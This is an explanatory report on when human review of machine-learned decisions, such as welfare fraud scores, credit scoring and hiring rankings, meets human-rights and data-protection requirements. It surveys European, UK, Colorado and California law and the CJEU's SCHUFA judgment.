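# Human review of machine-learned decisions: when it meets human-rights requirements

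## What human review means and why human-rights law asks for it

In human review of a machine-learned decision, a person examines a software output about someone, or the decision based on it. The software, called a machine-learned decision system, has learned from past data to score, rank or classify people. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, welfare agencies to choose which claims to send to a fraud investigator, employers to sort job applicants, and border authorities to choose which travellers to question. Laws in many countries require some form of human review, and courts and regulators have had to work out when a reviewer takes a real part in a decision rather than just signing it.

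The main human-rights treaties seldom mention human review. Lawyers derive the requirement from older rights, such as the right to a fair hearing, while data-protection law states it more explicitly. The reviewer's job depends on which right the requirement comes from.

### How past cases become a score

Suppose a welfare agency wants to find incorrect claims and has a file of old claims that its investigators have already checked. The file lists facts about each claim (household size, income pattern, how late the form arrived) and the result of the check. The agency trains a system by running a program that searches the file for combinations of facts that tended to go with incorrect claims. The trained system gives each new claim a score, roughly the share of similar past claims that turned out to be incorrect. The agency picks a threshold and treats every claim that scores above it as suspect.

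Bygrave (2000) distinguishes between making a profile (inferring characteristics from data) and applying it (treating a person according to those characteristics) in *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis of automated profiling. Rules on automated decisions mostly govern how profiles are applied.

Some errors are unavoidable even if the scores are accurate. Suppose 1,000 new claims all score 30 per cent, and 300 of them are incorrect. If the threshold is 25 per cent, the system flags all 1,000 claims and so wrongly flags 700 people with correct claims (false positives). If the threshold is 35 per cent, it flags none and misses the 300 incorrect claims (false negatives). No threshold gets both groups right, because the recorded facts do not distinguish them. More data may split the group further, but unless the recorded facts fully determine whether a claim is correct, some correct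 and incorrect claims will still get the same score.

The rarer incorrect claims are, the larger the share of flags that are false positives. If 100 of 10,000 claims are incorrect, and a system flags 90 of them along with 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones, it produces 495 false positives among 585 flags. About 85 per cent of the people flagged did nothing wrong, and a reviewer who does the job well should clear most of the files.

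### Where the person comes in

In decision support, a person makes the decision and the machine output is one input to it. A solely automated decision is one in which no person takes a meaningful part, even if someone formally signs it. Bygrave took "solely" to cover any decision that formally belongs to a person but that nobody actively assessed before it became final. On a very strict reading, hardly any decision would be solely automated, because people write every program, and the rule would protect almost nobody.

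*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions a human reviewer can hold. The reviewer is a gate if no decision comes out without their contribution, and a switch if the system decides by default and the reviewer may stop or change the result. For example, a caseworker who must approve each benefit cut is a gate, while a caseworker who has 24 hours to veto the cut before it goes through is a switch. Under a veto, the machine output stands if the caseworker does nothing. Baum and Laux state that neither position is enough by itself, since the reviewer also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. Human review is meaningful, in this sense, when the reviewer can and does form a judgement that may change the outcome.

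The timing of a review affects whom it helps. Review before a decision takes effect protects people who would never complain, including those who do not know that a system scored them. Review after a complaint may come too late to prevent a missed rent payment, but it lets the complainant bring facts that were never in the file. Periodic audits of a system's logs may improve later decisions without helping people who have already lost a benefit.

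Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias approves wrong outputs along with right ones, so no one can tell from the reviewer's signature whether an output was right.

### Deriving review from older rights

The legal argument relies mainly on two treaties, the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) and the European Convention on Human Rights (1950).

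Article 14 of the Covenant and Article 6 of the European Convention entitle people to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when they face a criminal charge or when their civil rights and obligations are in dispute. Neither article requires a judge to review every score. A claims officer is not a tribunal, but the European Court of Human Rights accepts that an administrative body may decide first if a court with sufficient power to re-examine the matter can hear the case afterwards. For most administrative decisions, the right therefore supports review after the decision, provided that the person learns enough about the machine output to contest it and the judge can examine the basis for it. Where the output goes to a judge, as with a risk score in a bail hearing, the right applies to the decision itself, because the tribunal must make that decision.

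The right to an effective remedy (Article 13 of the European Convention, Article 2 of the Covenant) comes closer to describing the powers a reviewer needs. The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention, explained in the report accompanying its 2024 treaty on AI that a remedy is effective if it can directly put the situation right, and accessible if it has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful for the person concerned. A complaints officer who can only run the same software again provides neither an effective remedy nor an accessible one. The drafters also recognised that people may be unable to seek a remedy in the first place, because they don't know that a system harmed them or lack the information to do anything about it.

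The right to private life (Article 8 of the European Convention, Article 17 of the Covenant) gives weaker support to human review specifically. Under Article 8, a public authority that interferes with private life must have a basis in law and keep the interference proportionate. A human reviewer can help the authority do this, but so can collecting less data or not building the system.

Article 14 of the European Convention and Article 26 of the Covenant forbid unjustified differences in treatment, but a system can produce them without anyone intending it, and human review may not catch them. If investigators used to visit one neighbourhood more than the rest, past records will contain more incorrect claims from that neighbourhood, and the system will give its residents higher risk scores. A reviewer looking at one case can hardly see this pattern, because it shows up only in the totals.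 Reviewers can also add to the problem through automation bias, which the Council of Europe's drafters list alongside unrepresentative training data as a documented source of discriminatory bias.

None of these articles mentions a human reviewer, and some support having one more strongly than others. The explicit rule on human review has a different history.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

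That history begins with a scandal in France, where a news report revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link all the data the state held on each citizen through a single identifier (Djeffal 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). The government's bill of 1976 would have banned fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Parliament extended the ban to private bodies and also outlawed decision support in courts.

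The reasons given in the 1977 parliamentary report are still sound. The legislators had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their humane character. They conceded that human decisions are fallible and did not claim that people decide better. They worried about a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where someone has to interpret the law. At the time this was a fear about the future. The Council of Europe's first data-protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, did not address the subject.

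France has kept a stricter rule for judges than for other decision-makers. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), adopted in April 2018 during a reform of French data-protection law, barred courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. It barred other decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they rested on such processing alone.

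The European Union took up the idea in its 1995 data-protection directive, which obliged every member state to adopt a rule on automated decisions. The European Commission had first proposed a general prohibition. The European Parliament added exceptions, and the final Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. This right was weaker than a prohibition because, as Bygrave pointed out, a state could comply by leaving each person to invoke it, so automated decisions went ahead whenever nobody did. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

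The Commission gave two reasons for the rule during the drafting, and both still appear in arguments today. One was that people lose the ability to influence decisions if institutions judge them only by their "data shadow". The other was that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second worry is about decisions in which a person takes part. A rule limited to solely automated decisions covers them only if approving the computer's result uncritically counts as not taking part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely", so it has the same problem.

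### The two Council of Europe treaties

The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), the modernised version of the 1981 treaty, comes closest to an express human-rights rule. Article 9(1)(a) gives every person a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This wording describes a right to be heard more than a right to a human decision-maker. According to the explanatory report, the person should have the chance to show that the data are inaccurate before anyone uses them, or that the profile does not fit their situation. In 2018, taking someone's views into consideration more or less required a person. Software can now read and answer a written objection, and the text leaves open whether that would be enough.

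Article 9(1)(c) adds a right to know, on request, the reasoning behind the processing. The report's example is a credit applicant, who should learn the logic behind a "yes" or "no" as well as the answer itself. Article 9(2) makes a large exception to the right in Article 9(1)(a), which does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The treaty is also not yet in force. It had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs by 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

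The Council's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers a broader subject but is vaguer about human review. Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights. It does not mention human review, and the omission was deliberate. *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces how the wording changed between drafts. The first draft, from June 2022, included a right to human review of decisions that AI systems made or substantially informed. That right was gone by July 2023. A bracketed mention of the "importance" of human review lasted until the final reading, then was removed too. The official record does not explain these changes because the drafting group met in private, but press reports attributed them to pressure from non-member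 states, chiefly the United States.

The explanatory report still mentions human review. The drafters wrote that where an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review before or after the decision by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Amoroso reads "should" as a recommendation, which seems right, particularly because the drafters disclaimed any authority to interpret the treaty. The explanatory report to Convention 108+ carries more weight because the Council's Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it.

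The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council member state.

Amoroso nevertheless thinks that human-rights law already makes human oversight compulsory, because states have a positive obligation to reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights. The European Court developed this obligation partly in cases about hazardous industry and environmental danger. Amoroso argues that AI systems fail in unpredictable ways. People also fail, but differently, because they understand what a case is about, so they can catch errors that a technical check would miss. If nothing else can catch those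 errors, the state must require a person to do it.

The legal part of this argument is plausible, but the factual part is easier to dispute. Many of Amoroso's examples are failures such as fabricated text and doctored inputs, which a competent reader might well spot. A fraud score usually fails by being right about the group but wrong about the individual claimant, and nothing on the page looks odd. Whether reviewers catch such errors is an empirical question, and Amoroso concedes that time pressure or deference to superiors can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. If reviewers mostly miss these errors, the duty to reduce risk remains, but it is no longer a reason to require human review.

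### What the review is for

Lawmakers have wanted human review for several reasons, and a review can serve one of them well and fail another completely.

In Amoroso's argument, the purpose of human review is to catch errors, which is probably the purpose most people have in mind. In the welfare example, the 700 correct claims and the 300 incorrect ones look the same in the recorded facts, so a reviewer who sees only those facts and the score has almost no way to tell them apart. To catch errors, the reviewer needs information the system did not have, such as a bank statement or what the claimant says in a phone call.

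Human review also serves a purpose separate from correcting mistakes, which is to hear the person affected. The Commission wrote in 1990 that individuals have an interest in taking part in important decisions, and Convention 108+ protects the same interest. An expert who corrected every mistake in the file without hearing from the claimant would not serve this purpose.

A reviewer who cannot explain a refusal gives the applicant no reasoning to challenge. Giving reasons depends on the organisation as much as on the reviewer. Bygrave inferred from the 1995 directive's right to know the logic of an automated decision that the decision-makers must understand that logic themselves, and must keep documents showing at least which categories of data the system uses and what part they play.

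Someone also has to answer for the result. This was the French legislators' concern in 1977, and the Framework Convention's explanatory report likewise calls for decisions that people can trace back to "specific individuals or entities". The words "or entities" allow an organisation to answer without naming an official. Naming an official who has no power to change the outcome would do little more than give people someone to blame.

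Bygrave also suggests that being judged by a machine may sometimes insult a person's dignity. If so, human review would be needed however accurate the machine was. Bygrave mainly limits the point to cases where the person had no reason to expect such treatment or the organisation has no good justification for it, and it is hard to see how a court would measure the insult. The other purposes are easier to test, though each needs its own evidence. For example, a record of corrected mistakes is evidence that reviewers catch errors, but not that a claimant had a chance to respond to the score.

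## Find out which law applies and what it asks of the reviewer

The laws that now require human review give it different roles. Under some, a decision is exempt from the rule if a reviewer takes a real part in making it. Under others, the organisation must always have a reviewer, or must provide one when the affected person asks. One system may come under several of these laws. For example, a Rotterdam bank that scores loan applicants must comply with the GDPR today and with the EU's AI Act from December 2027, and the two laws require different things of the same loan officer.

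### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A separate directive covers police and prosecutors when they deal with crime. Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

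Like the 1995 directive, Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to" such a decision. In their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), Europe's data-protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The EU's Court of Justice also treated it as a prohibition in 2023 in SCHUFA, a case about credit scores. An organisation therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) before it starts. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

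If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises automation, that law must set out the safeguards.

A loan officer can therefore be involved before or after the bank refuses a loan. Article 22 does not cover the refusal if the officer took a real part in it. If the refusal was automated and the applicant complains, the officer can provide the intervention that Article 22(3) requires by re-examining it. The guidelines warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" in the original decision. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result does not count as involved. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", so the person needs the authority and competence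 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When an officer re-examines a decision after a complaint, the guidelines call for a thorough assessment that includes anything the complainant has added. They also say that the organisation should record how far people take part, and at what stage, when it carries out the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such processing.

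If the officer's role is only token, the bank has been taking solely automated decisions all along, perhaps without an exception that permits them, and probably without giving applicants the information about the system's logic that Articles 13 to 15 require. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines make "actual influence on the result" the test but do not explain how to detect it. If a system is right about nearly every applicant, a conscientious officer will agree with it nearly every time, and the officer's record will look just like that of a colleague who accepts its results without checking them.

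### The Dutch authority's four headings

The Dutch data-protection authority, the AP, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025 that partly fills this gap. The guidance is not legally binding, but an organisation in the Netherlands can expect the AP to look for the same things in an investigation. The guidance has four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

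The first heading, people, concerns the reviewer's knowledge and freedom to disagree. If a clerk must write a justification for every departure from the score but not for agreeing with it, the extra work discourages the clerk from using their formal authority to depart from it.

Technology and design covers what the system shows the reviewer and how. A red "high risk" banner at the top of a file suggests an answer before the reviewer has read anything. A screen that shows a score but not what went into it gives the reviewer little to examine.

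Under process, an organisation has to consider where in the procedure the reviewer comes in and under what working conditions. This includes time pressure and whether the reviewer can get more information, for instance by phoning the applicant. Governance concerns who higher up is responsible for making sure the intervention works and for training the reviewers, and how the organisation finds out if reviewers have stopped disagreeing with the system.

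The guidance's main contribution is to show that most of this lies outside the reviewer's control. Organisations tend to respond to doubts about human review with a training course, which does not change a misleading screen or a daily quota. But the guidance sets no minimum time per file and no override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change) below which the AP would presume a rubber stamp, so two organisations could work through all four headings in good faith and end up with very different reviews.

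### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would set out when an organisation may take solely automated decisions, replacing the right not to be subject to them. The permitted cases would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

The substantive change concerns contracts. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so full automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A lender that could have loan officers decide has trouble passing this test. Under the proposal, a solely automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

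People would still have the right to human intervention after the decision. But many lenders and insurers could drop the officer who now looks at a file before a refusal and keep only the one who handles complaints, which would most hurt people who never complain.

The Commission put its changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal, which became law in July 2026. The change to Article 22 is in the other part of the package, which is not yet law, so the 2018 wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a new text.

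### The United Kingdom after February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. An organisation may now take solely automated decisions on any ordinary legal basis if it offers safeguards. The old restriction survives mainly for sensitive data, where the organisation needs explicit consent or must meet narrow conditions tied to a substantial public interest.

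Article 22A also puts into statute a test that the EU left to guidelines. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which arrangements do or do not count. A future government could therefore decide whether, say, a thirty-second check of a flagged claim is meaningful involvement without any evidence about what such checks achieve.

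The safeguards in Article 22C resemble those in EU law. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

Police forces and other law-enforcement bodies follow parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, in force since the same day. Unlike Article 22A, these rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect. They also let the body withhold all the usual safeguards if informing the person would obstruct an investigation, or endanger public security or other people's rights. The body must instead reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may not know about the decision or the review, and so has no chance to be heard.

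The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection authority, published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. Its older *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* set a fairly demanding standard for reviewers. They should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The draft may change after consultation, so an organisation designing a review now would do well to meet the older standard and check the details against the final version.

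### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a person takes the final decision, so its oversight duties apply in full to high-risk systems that only support decisions. High-risk systems are either used for purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, border control and several kinds of policing, or part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A provider can argue that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

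Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is an odd requirement for a design, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but people who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it.

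Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. However, the deployer cannot make oversight effective through training if the provider has built a system whose output no employee can interpret.

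Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system may ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to have the decision reviewed, so a person who wants a review has to rely on the GDPR or national law.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to be of much use before December 2027.

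### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. It has the strictest rule on human decisions in EU law. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, so a platform cannot deactivate a driver's account automatically and offer a review afterwards.

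The rest of Article 10 concerns supervision of the system as a whole. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and must have enough staff to do this supervision. The overseers need competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions. Article 10 also protects them against dismissal and other retaliation for doing this work, which no other law in this section does. This protection matters because an employee who expects to be punished for overriding decisions is unlikely to use that authority.

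Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The explanation must come from a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision. For the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker may then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The article does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who took the original decision.

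Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline cannot simply sue the platform under Article 11. Until the national statute takes effect, the platform's duties there come mainly from the GDPR.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower statute that applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

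The Act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services if the output of an automated tool "materially influences" them. To meet this test, the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A recruiter who reads the ranking and then makes up their own mind may still be making a covered decision. The Act has no revenue threshold and also applies to non-profit organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

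However, the Act has large exclusions. Most of it does not apply to health-care organisations under the federal privacy law for medical records, except when they act as employers, and insurers that comply with Colorado's own statute on insurance algorithms count as compliant with the Act. The Act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, which could affect a system like the welfare agency's in the previous section. The Act covers public benefits, but the agency could argue that a score for finding incorrect claims is a fraud-prevention tool. The exclusion ends with the words "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether they limit the whole exclusion or only its last item. The agency's argument would be weaker if it cut benefits based on the score than if it only sent an investigator.

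When a covered decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain-language account of the decision, the tool's role in it and their rights. The person may then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act does not define that phrase, and an organisation that refuses thousands of people a week will be tempted to interpret it in its own favour.

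This statute defines the review in more detail than any of the others. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the "relevant, available primary evidence" and may not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. This information need not include the source code or other trade secrets. The developer must supply instructions for the review and tell the organisation if it is withholding information.

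"Primary evidence" is probably the most useful phrase here because it would lead a lender's reviewer to check the applicant's payslips, which may show an error that is not visible in the score. The review also matters because the Act's right to correct personal data does not cover scores, predictions or opinions, so an applicant whose data are all accurate but whose score is misleading has no other remedy under the Act.

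The statute does not mention whether the reviewer must be independent, so that question falls to the attorney general's rules. The attorney general's office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. As the law firm Ogletree summarised the draft, the reviewer should not, "whenever feasible", be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that the reviewer is not to use the automated tool in the review.

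Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revised October draft still demanded more than the statute, which the Chamber said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But the statutory definition also includes the primary evidence, the ban on defaulting to the output, and the information about the tool. The Chamber has a better case on independence, although the statute directs the attorney general to "clarify and implement" the right to review, and a rule about who may conduct a review arguably does that.

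*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026. Under the rules, a score is presumed to have influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it. An organisation takes the least risk under both the statute and the rules if it gives the review to someone outside the original decision-maker's chain of command and has that person work from the evidence without rerunning the tool.

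Enforcement looks weak, at least at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives individuals no new right to sue. If the attorney general thinks an organisation can fix a violation, the organisation gets a notice and 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period ends in 2030. For the first budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The department announced with its October draft that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Crenshaw complained that this statement does not bind the department, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months or for staged dates.

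Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended altogether after Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April. Organisations have reason to be cautious about relying on this, because the suit challenged the 2024 statute, which the new Act has replaced, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the date the duties begin.

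### California

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions that also start on 1 January 2027, but they are much closer in structure to Article 22 of the GDPR. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement under the rules, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

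The rules don't apply to a business whose reviewers pass this test. Otherwise, the business must either let people opt out in favour of another procedure or offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It must also explain beforehand how the system works and what part, if any, a person plays. Among other exceptions, a company need not offer the opt-out or the appeal for a hiring tool used solely to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

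Fewer organisations have to comply than in Colorado. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy statute, meaning those that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, process data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules do not cover government benefits or insurance.

California's legislators have also tried to pass a separate law for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947 in 2026. Under SB 947, an employer that relies on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers would need a person to check the system's output against other information first. Employers should confirm the bill's status and final wording before designing a review around it.

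### One hiring tool under five laws

Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter opens the files of only the top 40. The other 360 are rejected without anyone reading their applications.

In the EU, the 360 rejections are probably solely automated decisions, however careful the recruiter was with the top 40. The employer needs an exception under Article 22, and will struggle to show that the automation was necessary for a contract. In the UK, the employer needs no such exception unless the tool uses sensitive data, but it must let the 360 obtain human intervention. In Colorado, a rejected applicant may ask for a review because the ranking clearly affected the outcome. In California, the rules apply because the recruiter analysed nothing about the 360, but the exception for hiring tools may remove the right to opt out or appeal. From December 2027, the AI Act will require an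 EU employer to have competent people oversee the whole tool, including how it treats the 40.

If the recruiter reads all 400 files and often departs from the ranking, Article 22, its British successor and the California rules no longer apply. The AI Act's duties do not change, and Colorado's may also still apply if the ranking had some effect on who got an interview.

| Law | Trigger | When a person acts | What the person needs | Applies from |
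|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Before the decision, to stay outside the rule; otherwise usually on request | Authority, competence, all relevant data (from the guidelines) | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Arts. 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | As under the GDPR | Undefined in statute; ministers may specify | 5 February 2026 |
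| AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26 | High-risk system, even as decision support | While the system is in use | Competence, training, authority, support; output they can interpret and reverse | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system | Afterwards, on request; explanation only | No requirement | Little effect before December 2027 |
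| Platform Work Directive, Art. 10 | Automated monitoring or decisions by a work platform | Before any suspension or termination; evaluation every two years | Competence, training, authority, protection from retaliation | National law, due 2 December 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Art. 11 | Decision that a system took or supported | Afterwards, on request; reply within two weeks | Competence, training and authority (contact person) | National law, due 2 December 2026 |
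| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that an output materially influenced | Afterwards, on request | Authority, training, primary evidence, information about the output | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | Before the decision, to stay outside the rules; otherwise on appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | Ability to interpret the output, other relevant information, authority | 1 January 2027 |

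Almost every law in the table requires the reviewer to have authority to change the result, and most require some form of competence or training. An organisation whose reviewers must refer every disagreement to a superior will have trouble under all of these laws. The laws differ more on what information the reviewer needs. Colorado requires the reviewer to consider evidence from outside the system as well as understand the output, and the GDPR guidelines and the California rules also call for the reviewer to look beyond the score. The AI Act focuses on understanding the system, so an overseer could satisfy Article 14 without opening an applicant's file.

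None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. The AI Act's requirement of "necessary support" and the Platform Work Directive's requirement of enough staff imply that reviewers need time, and the Dutch guidance addresses working conditions directly. The directive's two-week limit protects workers from delay, but a platform with too few reviewers can meet it by having them spend less time on each case.

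The laws also differ widely in how the person affected can enforce them. Under the GDPR, someone who received a token review can complain to a data-protection authority and sue for damages. In Colorado, the same person can only report the matter to the attorney general, unless another law, such as the state's anti-discrimination statute, gives them a claim.

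## Find out where the decision is made

Reviewers can only correct decisions that reach them. Organisations tend to put the reviewer at the last step, and by then software may already have turned most people away or determined what the reviewer will see. Anyone checking a review therefore first has to find out which steps produce a decision about someone.

### Tracing a case from data to outcome

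Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. Its software drops 80 applicants whose addresses it cannot match to a register. It then obtains a credit score for each of the other 920 and refuses the 220 who score below a cut-off. Of the remaining 700, it approves 550 and sends 150 borderline cases to a loan officer.

| Step | People entering | Result | Who looks at the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|
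| Address match | 1,000 | 80 excluded | Nobody |
| Credit-score cut-off | 920 | 220 excluded | Nobody |
| Sorting by risk | 700 | 550 approved, 150 sent for inspection | Nobody |
| Loan officer | 150 | 90 approved, 60 refused | The officer |

The loan officer reviewed only 60 of the 360 applications the lender turned down. The officer may do the job very well, and an auditor who opened the officer's 150 files might find phone calls, payslips and many approvals, but those files would not include the other 300 refusals.

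To produce a table like this, it helps to start with closed cases, including several refusals, and trace each one from the letter the person received back to the input data, because a process diagram may show only what managers intended. It also helps to mark each point where the process excludes people, ranks them or sends them for inspection. In practice, a ranking excludes everyone below the point where the reader stops, even though it formally excludes nobody. The manager who chose the cut-off in the example does not count as a reviewer, because they set a rule without examining anyone's application.

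Staff may not recognise what a tool is doing. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, an article on risk profiling by Dutch public bodies, Çapkurt (2025) reports that Amsterdam's city government denied that three of its algorithms, including one for detecting illegal subletting, profiled people. The city's audit office concluded that all three did, and suggested that officials and suppliers disliked the word "profiling". Asking what each step does to people is safer than asking whether it counts as "profiling" or a "decision".

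### SCHUFA: the score as a decision

The leading judgment on where the decision lies in such a chain is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose score was in dispute. The agency predicts whether people will repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the scores to banks and other clients.

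A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

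The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says the term "may include a measure", and the CJEU read it broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. Because software had produced the score, the Court readily accepted that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. On the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is a decision under Article 22 when the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

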